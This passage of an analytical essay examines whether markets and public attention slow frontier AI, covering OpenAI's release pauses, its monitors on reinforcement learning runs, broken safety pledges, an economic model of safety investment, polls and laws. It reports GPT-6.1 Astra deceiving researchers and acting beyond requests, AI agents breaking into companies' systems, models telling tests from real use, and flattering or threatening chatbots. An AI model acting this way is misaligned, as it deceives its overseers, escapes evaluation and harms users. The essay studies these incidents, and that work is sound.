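No laboratory can foresee everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, and OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI in steps. In 2019 it released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse before releasing each larger one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is coming, and that developers learn more from a series of modest releases than from one big one.

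In an interview with Ilya Sutskever, Patel made the argument with examples from engineering. He said aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of any field in which engineers had made something safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand.

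The comparison works for failures that are easy to see and possible to repair. After a crash, investigators can find the cause and manufacturers can change the design. A model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious harm would give no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

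Learning from releases also requires being able to withdraw a bad one. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. In July 2025 Altman gave this as a reason for delaying the company's first open model in years for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model the next month.

OpenAI now releases individual models in steps too. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Limiting access makes misuse less likely, but a small group finds fewer faults than the public would.

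### Sutskever's prediction

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The company's default plan was to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker products first. Sutskever said this would keep it out of the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs.

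But over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI early and gradually. He said that people, including most of those who build AI, find it hard to imagine powerful AI, and that reading an essay about what AI will do has much less effect than watching AI do it. He thought companies were relaxed because current AI makes mistakes and so doesn't feel powerful. Once AI did feel powerful, he predicted, companies would become "much more paranoid", fierce competitors would work together on safety, and governments and the public would want to act.

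OpenAI became more cautious with its Astra model and slowed its release. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" means that a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this was the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of such concerns.

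The slowdown affected research as well as releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, and Astra came out six days later.

Some of the new precautions were meant to last. Automated monitors now watch every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the inference it covers. If this applied to all research compute and the total stayed the same, about 17 percent less would be left for research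 itself. With ε at 1/2, as in Gan's model, research would slow by about 9 percent. After a little over five months, the monitoring would have delayed research as much as stopping it all for two weeks. The actual slowdown is smaller because much research compute goes to work that doesn't need this monitoring.

This supports Sutskever's prediction that companies would become more careful as AI became more powerful, but it doesn't show that selling AI made them more careful. OpenAI was responding to tests of a model that no customer had used and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff were already worried by what they had seen before the public saw anything.

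Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. A month later, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, which suggests that Anthropic's leaders may have been just as worried.

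Cooperation between rivals has been modest so far. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, probably the "first small step" that Sutskever mentioned. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that American competition law may discourage companies from going further, even where working together would clearly make AI safer. For example, if rivals agreed to pause development, regulators might treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 to clarify what the law allows.

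### What companies changed after incidents

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Ten days later, after the chatbot had insulted and threatened some of them, the company limited conversations to five questions each because long ones seemed to confuse the model. Microsoft began to relax the limit four days after that, and by June it allowed 30 questions. The publicity doesn't seem to have driven people away, since Microsoft announced in March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Embarrassment gave the company a reason to fix the fault quickly, but it had little cause to regret launching early.

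OpenAI was even quicker to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, starting within about three days of completing its release. Some expert testers had noticed beforehand that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it and there was no specific test for flattery. OpenAI later added such tests and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good.

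Customers have not consistently pushed companies to be more careful. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models scored about as well as other models on standard tests, so neither the tests nor customer satisfaction would have revealed the problem.

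Lawsuits took longer to have an effect. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The company announced new protections the same day and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. More families sued. In November 2025, 13 months after the first suit, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no jury decided how responsible it was.

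The legal risk extended beyond Character.AI. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. In March 2026 it indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT, this time acting before the feature could harm anyone. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system for checking users' ages made too many errors and that advisers feared the feature could encourage suicide. Safety was not the only reason, since investors had also objected and OpenAI was moving away from risky consumer products in general.

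OpenAI also acted before release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. Gangwar reports that it tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. These problems appeared even though its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to be an improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

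OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and released its replacement, GPT-6.2, on November 17, so customers waited at most seven extra weeks. The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 may have had a longer effect on OpenAI's procedures. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would make a full, evidence-based case that the risk is acceptable, as in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI describes this as a goal it has yet to reach.

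It is hard to tell how much of this caution came from the market. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that lies about its work or opens applications without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back. But the same faults could be catastrophic in a more capable model, and Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

### Launch dates and testing time

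Competition can also shorten the time available for testing. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had just days to assess the company's latest models, which people familiar with the tests blamed on competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR also said it had only a short time to test o3 before its release that April.

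OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Some reduction in testing is reasonable when models come out more often and each differs less from the last. But according to the report, testers sometimes examined an earlier version of a model than the one released. Even efficient tests of an earlier version might miss problems that arose late in training.

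The GPT-4o launch in May 2024 is a clearer case of a deadline taking priority over safety testing. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a preset launch date. The company denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff.

Astra's delay shows that OpenAI can still extend testing when the results are alarming enough. OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends and can block it before employees use it. A check at that stage faces less launch pressure because the company hasn't yet promised the model to anyone. It also covers models the company never sells.

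### What happened to safety pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, with Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike in charge. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had left days earlier, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

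Even a company that kept such a promise could soon be using very little of its compute for safety. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, so a fifth of the starting amount would have been only about 1 percent of the total by the end. If the company had pledged a fixed share of all future compute, the amount for safety would have grown with the total, but the pledge would have required far more compute.

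Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping the promise. Customers can tell when a chatbot gives bad answers, but not how many chips a research team receives. So although OpenAI lost staff and damaged its reputation by breaking the promise, it probably lost few sales.

Companies have also made some commitments conditional on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment.

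Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, whatever other companies did, if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

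Gan's model, in which each company fears losing its lead, predicts this kind of behaviour. The argument is reasonable if a company's rivals really would continue, but every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks. The reports make its safety work easier to examine but don't commit the company to stopping.

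### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Many people use AI through a business that has built a service on someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a supply chain, with one AI provider and several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, but the provider is not directly harmed.

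Both can make accidents rarer by collecting data and using it for safety training. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. It bargains with each firm over the price of using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The model measures safety by the amount of useful training data behind each firm's chatbot:

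- safety level = firm's own data + (provider's data)^ρ
- accident cost per unit sold = b / (safety level)^β

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data suits a particular firm's needs. The cost of accidents to the firm is b, and β describes how quickly more data reduces that cost. Each firm then aims for a certain level of safety:

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is how much a firm's profit rises when its unit costs fall, and λ is the price of safety data. If the provider's work falls short of the target, the firm makes up the difference. Otherwise, the firm adds nothing.

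Competition affects the target in two ways. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would be best for the industry's combined profit. But when more firms share the market, each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1. Its values are scaled so that the target with two firms is 100.

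| Competing firms | Safety each firm aims for | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and customers' gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten firms, each aims for twice the safety that would maximise the industry's profit, but a third less than if it had only one rival. The last column includes what customers gain as buyers but not any harm they suffer in accidents, so it doesn't show how much safety would be best for society.

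The provider benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model. Suppose it charges a subscription and has as much bargaining power as each firm. It then receives half the benefit that its safety work brings them. If ρ is 1/2 and the firms still add their own data, the provider collects only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so their chatbots are no less safe, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider does all the safety work, its underinvestment can make the chatbots less safe.

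Tsoy also finds that the effect of regulation depends on whom it covers:

- A minimum safety level for the firms' finished products makes them safer if it is above the firms' own target, and otherwise changes nothing.
- A minimum for the provider's model may only shift costs at first, because firms cut back their own work as the provider does more. The finished products become safer once the provider's work alone exceeds the firms' target.
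- Higher fines raise the target. With β at 1, doubling the cost of accidents to the firms raises it by 41 percent and makes accidents about 29 percent rarer.
- Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes nothing except the price of the model, because the provider charges more to cover it.

Very strict rules could make AI unprofitable, leading firms to stop using it or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy's results assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly.

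The model suits a company that sells mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does, better than one with a famous chatbot. When ChatGPT or a Character.AI chatbot harms someone, its developer faces the lawsuit and bad publicity itself. In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for new costs of its own. This raises safety if training can prevent most accidents, but otherwise the new costs may reduce profits so much that everyone invests less.

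Free models could also weaken the incentive to be careful. A firm that uses a model anyone can download doesn't benefit from a paid provider's safety work, so its product is generally less safe in Tsoy's theoretical model.

### Harms to people who aren't customers

Tsoy considers only ordinary accidents that more data can make rarer, not catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues explain that the market may handle other harms badly because companies have less reason to prevent a harm that is spread over many people, appears much later or is hard to trace to its source. Many of the people AI may harm are neither its users nor its buyers, so they can't punish the company by leaving.

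Lawsuits could make companies pay for such harms, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law is well suited to AI. It can be hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their safety work private. It may also be unclear whether responsibility lies with the model's developer, the business that built a service on it or the person who used it.

The formula for the firms' target gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With β at 1, the target rises with the square root of the accident costs the firm itself pays, so a firm that pays for only 1 percent of the harm it causes would aim for a tenth of the safety it would choose if it paid for everything. Even a perfect legal system could not make a firm pay in full for a catastrophe whose damage exceeded everything the firm owned.

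This suggests that markets reward companies for preventing harms that customers notice, and much less for preventing rare, delayed or catastrophic harms to others. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI corrected rude and flattering chatbots within days, while OpenAI's promise of compute for controlling future AI lapsed with little effect on sales. Sexual images of real people, an example Bengio and colleagues use, also fit this pattern. In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make such images of women and children without their consent. These users were getting what they wanted, and the victims often weren't customers. xAI first limited image generation on its social network to paying subscribers, then blocked many such edits after governments had threatened or begun to act.

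But in other cases, customers can like the behavior that harms them, even when the harm is obvious to outsiders. Customers noticed GPT-4o's flattery, for example, and some of them wanted it back.

Companies have also taken precautions against catastrophe without customers asking for them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most customers gain nothing from these safeguards, and some have harmless questions about biology refused. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a similar precaution, although business customers also have reason to worry about a model that can break into well-protected systems.

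These precautions probably owe more to staff who fear a catastrophe, the companies' written policies and the prospect of regulation than to sales. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. But a company can rewrite its policy when competition makes it expensive to follow, as Anthropic did, whereas it can't stop customers from leaving if they dislike its chatbot.

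OpenAI's later proposals suggest that it doesn't expect the market to reward this kind of caution. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice, but they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. If customers paid enough extra for such safeguards, a developer could afford to pause without waiting for its rivals to agree.

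## Whether public attention leads governments to slow AI or to hurry it

Public attention can slow AI through government only if people become worried, politicians act on that worry, and the resulting rules limit research. By December 2026, most Americans were worried and many had voted against data centres, but neither the United States nor the European Union had limited how fast companies could develop AI.

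### Whether using AI makes people worry

Americans became more worried about AI around the time ChatGPT became famous. In Pew's surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 percent again in June 2026. The share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Publicity around ChatGPT's launch probably raised concern, but the growth in use since then has not much changed the overall level of concern.

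Familiarity doesn't explain the changes in opinion either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

At any given time, people who use AI tend to worry less than people who don't. In a 2025 Gallup survey described in BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 71 percent of daily users of generative AI considered it just another advance that people would learn to use, compared with 35 percent of people who never used it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that heavier users were also less likely to support a ban, although this finding applies only to a ban on AI that has experiences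 of its own.

This doesn't show that using AI calms people, because those who distrust it may avoid it. Young adults are an exception to the pattern. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet 48 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year.

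Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent felt worried about the risks. Someone can therefore help fund AI research by subscribing to a chatbot and still want the government to slow that research.

### How much voters care

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew found that 63 percent held this view in February 2026, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 percent in late September. Between the two surveys, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a researcher left Anthropic, warning of human extinction. The surveys used different wording, but their similar results suggest that these events changed few minds about the pace.

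Support for slowing down is a little lower. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 55 percent of people thought it would be good to slow AI development.

However, few people put AI first when they vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that AI came last among the issues that drove votes in the November midterm elections, at 1 percent. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked far above AI before the election. Yet data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). These results can both be true because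 a voter can care about a nearby data centre but care more about the price of food.

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them. It is hard to say how many votes that anger changed. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

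Voters also have no obvious party to reward for slowing AI down. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A politician can take this as a demand for action, but people who expect rules to fail may not campaign hard for them.

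### What laws and agreements limit

Since 2023, campaigners and some legislators have proposed limits on the speed of AI development, but governments and companies have mostly adopted measures that require testing and reporting.

| Measure | Main content | What it limits | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Speed | No developer agreed |
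| EU AI Act, duties for general models, from August 2025 | Document models, test the largest for serious risks, report incidents | Release, in serious cases | Law |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Neither | Law |
| Early-access agreements, May 2026 | Let US officials examine models before release | Neither directly | Voluntary |
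| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development | Speed | Bill, not law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety controls and audits | Neither | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about incidents | Neither | Voluntary |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter eight days after GPT-4 came out. Thousands of people signed it, including well-known AI researchers. Google and other developers kept working on new models, but no released model beat GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index for almost a year, which could have looked like a pause to someone who followed only public models.

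The EU AI Act comes closer to restricting companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general models, and in serious cases it can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The company could still use that model for research. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay mostly helps businesses that use AI for tasks such as hiring, so it has little effect on the pace of frontier research.

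The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the European Commission announced that the ban took effect in December 2026. Public anger seems to produce rules fastest when the harm is obvious and the product is easy to name.

California's SB 53 makes large developers explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law makes it harder for companies to hide safety problems, and it gives outsiders a basis for stricter rules later. But a White House proposal could prevent those rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the proposal, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

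The early-access agreements cover Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that a centre in the Commerce Department will assess their models for national security risks before release. The assessments could lead a company to delay a launch, but by then it has already trained the model.

Of the measures in the table, only the pause letter and the bill to ban superintelligence would directly slow research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, which would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, 2026). After the election, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.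 Democrats will control that Congress, but Trump opposes slowing AI and could veto a ban. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

International agreement has been weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call in November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

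### The White House accord

Trump's main response to the AI incidents of 2026 was a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
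2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways, and would meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

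*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but said it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he saw less need for further measures. But Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

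In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race. Every company still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from getting ahead of its rivals. Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't change this incentive.

The audits could still make AI safer if they led companies to do more or better safety work. Gan's model suggests that companies would then give up some of the added safety to go faster, because speed would be less dangerous for them. The table shows the results for three racing companies, with lengths calculated from the paper's formula.

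| Effect of the audits | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 10% | 58.9% | 17.1 months | 67.5% |
| Safety's share rises to 25% | 75% | 15.8 months | 53.6% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61.3% | 16.9 months | 66.1% |

With safety at 25 percent and a common rule on research shares as well, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. By this estimate, audits are worth having but achieve far less than a limit on speed.

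The third row also shows a weakness in the model. Safety and capability research together use all the compute and leave none for customers. Companies in the model accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the period. Real companies need that revenue, so they would have to take at least some of the extra safety compute from research. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, uses compute that could have gone to experiments. Strict audits might therefore slow research slightly instead of speeding it up.

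The model also leaves out what happens when an auditor finds something alarming. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 after worrying test results, and an outside evaluator's findings could lead another company to do the same. But the accord doesn't require a company to stop training or publish the auditor's findings, so the public may never learn that there was a reason to stop.

### Calls to slow down from inside the companies

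Some of the strongest pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from people who build AI. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but the signatories had more direct knowledge of the research.

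In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Such resignations may add to outside pressure but also make the companies less cautious, since the people most willing to object are leaving.

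Amodei, who had called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12, set out more detailed proposals on November 30 in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants US law to include:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of employees
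- a government power to block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or internal use
- a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

The waiting period would slow research by delaying researchers' use of their company's best model. If a company finishes a model in March and the wait is 90 days, its researchers have to use an older model until June, so they make less progress in those months. The next model then comes later, and so does its help with the one after that. The company could still sell the new model to customers during the wait.

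In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. The two milestones used are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
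| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The first row also assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Companies would have reason to describe many improvements as too minor to count.

Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The second row assumes that the policy stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, which the company hasn't promised. Lifland also estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. Researchers can keep developing new methods during the delay and use them when the run begins.

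Lifland supports most of the proposals but thinks they don't go nearly far enough. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Even then, Lifland would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

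The disagreement depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei seems to think the United States could make the risk very small mostly by slowing its own companies. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by one country would not last long enough. If Lifland is right, a waiting period that gains five months is useful mainly as practice for a stronger rule.

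Fear of China may be a weaker objection to a modest slowdown. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. That effect is hard to measure and shrinks as Chinese companies make more discoveries of their own.

In August the AI Futures Project had proposed several stronger rules. One is a temporary pause during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Another would let companies automate research only with models at least nine months old, a wait three times as long as Amodei's upper figure. The project's preferred system would cap each company's risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Over 18 months, a company at that limit would still run a risk of about one in six.

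None of these rules is law. So far, the people calling for pacing have obtained a short experiment at one company, Anthropic, whose rivals have made no matching promise. The letter and essays may matter more later, because they give legislators specific rules to adopt if another incident makes them want to act quickly.

### Opposition to data centres

Local voters have done more than national politicians to obstruct AI companies. In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centres and other developments.

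People opposed data centres for several reasons, including electricity bills, water use and noise. Some of the opposition was about AI itself. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that broader anxieties about AI and old distrust of technology companies influenced how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered why anyone needed more when their navigation apps and Netflix already worked.

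A local vote can stop a data centre without slowing AI much. Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, counted at least 25 American data-centre projects that companies cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. That is about 13 percent of the demand from all American data centres in 2024, which BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put at almost 35 gigawatts.

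Delays affect more projects than cancellations do. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025. That is almost a quarter of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested in all of 2025. But companies spend the money for a large project over several years, and many of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

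These figures overstate the loss to AI research. Builders sometimes propose more sites than they need, and a company that loses one can often build in another state or abroad. Much of the capacity would have served ordinary cloud computing or AI customers rather than research, and frontier developers can outbid other users for what remains.

If opposition did leave frontier developers with 10 percent less research compute, however, AI would be a little under four weeks behind where it would otherwise be. That is the same length of time as in the estimate in which ChatGPT's launch accounted for 10 percent of research compute.

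Opposition would matter more if it slowed the growth of compute year after year. If opposition lengthened the doubling time of compute in Gan's scenario from six months to seven, the last stage of development would take about 19 months instead of 18. So even a lasting shortage of sites would slow research only modestly, unless the shortage became much more severe than in 2025.

It could become more severe. The cancellations of 2025 came before the votes of November 2026, and Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against reading the results as a national mandate, because some places want the construction and the money it brings.

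### How attention speeds AI up

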